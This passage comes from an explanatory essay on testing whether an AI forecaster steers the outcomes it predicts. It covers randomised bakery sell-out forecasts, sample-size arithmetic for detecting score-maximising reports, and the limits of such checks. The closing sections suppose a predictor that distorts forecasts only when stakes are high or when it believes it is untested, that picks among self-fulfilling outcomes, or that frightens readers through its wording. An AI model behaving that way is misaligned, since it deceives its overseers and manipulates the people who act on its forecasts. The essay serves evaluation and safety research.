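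#### Measuring the response

The developers first publish numbers chosen at random, with no forecast on some days, and record how often shops sell out in each case. The choice has to be random because a predictor's own forecasts will be high on days that would be busy anyway. The results estimate P(sell-out | do(F)) for each forecast F, in the *do* notation that Boeken and colleagues also use.

If the response is a straight line, 200 shop-days with a forecast of 0 and 200 with a forecast of 1 would locate the fixed point to within about seven percentage points. The developers also need to test several forecasts in between, because two values can't show whether the response is a straight line. In the bank-run example, a line through the results at 0 and 1 would put the fixed point at 0.60 and miss the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9.

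Some of these random forecasts will be badly wrong, so customers should know about the test. But customers who know may pay less attention to the forecasts, and the measured response may then be weaker than the real one.

#### Comparing the predictor's answers

The developers then ask the predictor to forecast each case twice, once for a day when nobody will see the forecast before noon and once for a day when customers will. They can compare the forecast that customers will see with four reference values.

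| Forecast for publication | Sell-out rate it produces | Policy it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | Ignores readers |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | Matches its own effects |
| 0.85 | 0.76 | Maximises the log score |
| 1.00 | 0.82 | Maximises the Brier score |

The unread answer is a control. If the predictor gives 0.50 when nobody will read its answer and 1.00 when customers will, it is behaving like a score-maximiser. If it gives 1.00 both times, it is probably just overconfident, like the model with the rescaled rewards.

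With a response this strong, the difference is easy to see. A predictor that claims certainty when the real rate is 0.82 has a 95% chance of being wrong at least once in 16 days. Weaker responses are much harder. If customers react half as strongly, with f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is still 0.70, but the best report under the Brier score is 0.767 and the rate it produces is 0.713. To tell a report p from a true rate q at the 95% level, the developers need roughly

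n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / (p − q)²

resolved cases, which comes to about 280. At that number the margin of error only just equals the gap, so the check would miss the error about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many cases.

| Published forecast | True rate | Cases for the margin to equal the gap | Cases for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 63 | 130 |
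| 0.848 | 0.759 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 280 | 560 |
| 0.711 | 0.701 | 7,200 | 14,800 |

The last row is the score-maximising report when the response has a slope of only 0.05. The check would almost certainly miss it in practice, but the forecast would be off by only one percentage point.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. But ten bakeries in one city share the same weather, and even a correlation of 0.1 between shops on the same day would raise the 280 to about 520. The developers should also stop updating the model during the check, so that it doesn't change while they are measuring it.

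An error of this size still doesn't prove steering, because overconfidence could also turn 0.713 into 0.767. Comparing the error on published forecasts with the error on unread ones would help, but that comparison is noisier and needs about 550 cases in each group. Repeating the test where customers react more strongly would be more convincing, because steering should make the error grow with the response and there is no reason to expect overconfidence to do the same.

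#### Testing for trades between answers

The developers can look for trades between answers by randomly varying which questions follow. On some days they could tell the predictor that it will answer ten more questions about the same shops, and on others that this is its last question. A myopic predictor should give the same forecast either way. The unit tests from 2020 are easy to add. They test a training method and don't directly assess a finished model, so a company could run them whenever it changes how it trains or selects its models.

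If the model's written reasoning never mentions customers' reactions, that is only weak evidence that the forecast ignores them. Xu and colleagues report evidence that many language-model forecasts are largely settled before the model writes its reasoning, and that models sometimes reach conclusions their stated steps don't support. Reasoning that does mention customers' reactions would still be a good reason to investigate.

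### What a predictor could still hide

A predictor can pass a test on questions about bread and still fail on questions about banks. It might distort its answers only when the stakes are high, or when it predicts that nobody is testing it. Testing on higher-stakes questions would give better evidence, but randomising those forecasts would do real damage. Important questions are also often unique, so nobody could run the hundreds of trials needed to estimate how depositors respond to forecasts about one particular bank.

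The check also can't detect a predictor that chooses between fixed points. If the newspaper's AI publishes 0.9 and the bank has a 90% chance of a run, the forecast is accurate, so the check finds no error. Looking at its forecasts for many banks wouldn't reveal the choice either. An AI that maximised its score among the fixed points would publish 0.1 or 0.9 and never 0.6, but so would one that had only been retrained repeatedly.

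Hudson and Treutlein offer some reassurance about which fixed points are likely to arise. If a forecast shows people that their plans will turn out badly for them, they will usually do something else, so the forecast won't come true. Self-fulfilling forecasts should therefore tend to look good to the people who act on them. But this fails when each person gains by acting on bad news, as when investors sell before a fall or depositors withdraw their money during a bank run. Hudson and Treutlein say that researchers still understand this kind of selection among fixed points poorly.

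A test with random numbers covers only the effects of numbers. If the predictor also writes the text of the bulletin, it could frighten readers with its wording while giving an ordinary probability. A developer who wants the result to apply after release should publish the number alone or have someone else write the text.

A pass also applies only to the model tested. The recommenders on the toy news site showed no extra influence until they were more than 60% accurate, and nobody knows where a similar threshold might lie for a language model. Developers would need to repeat the check with each more capable version before people rely on its forecasts.
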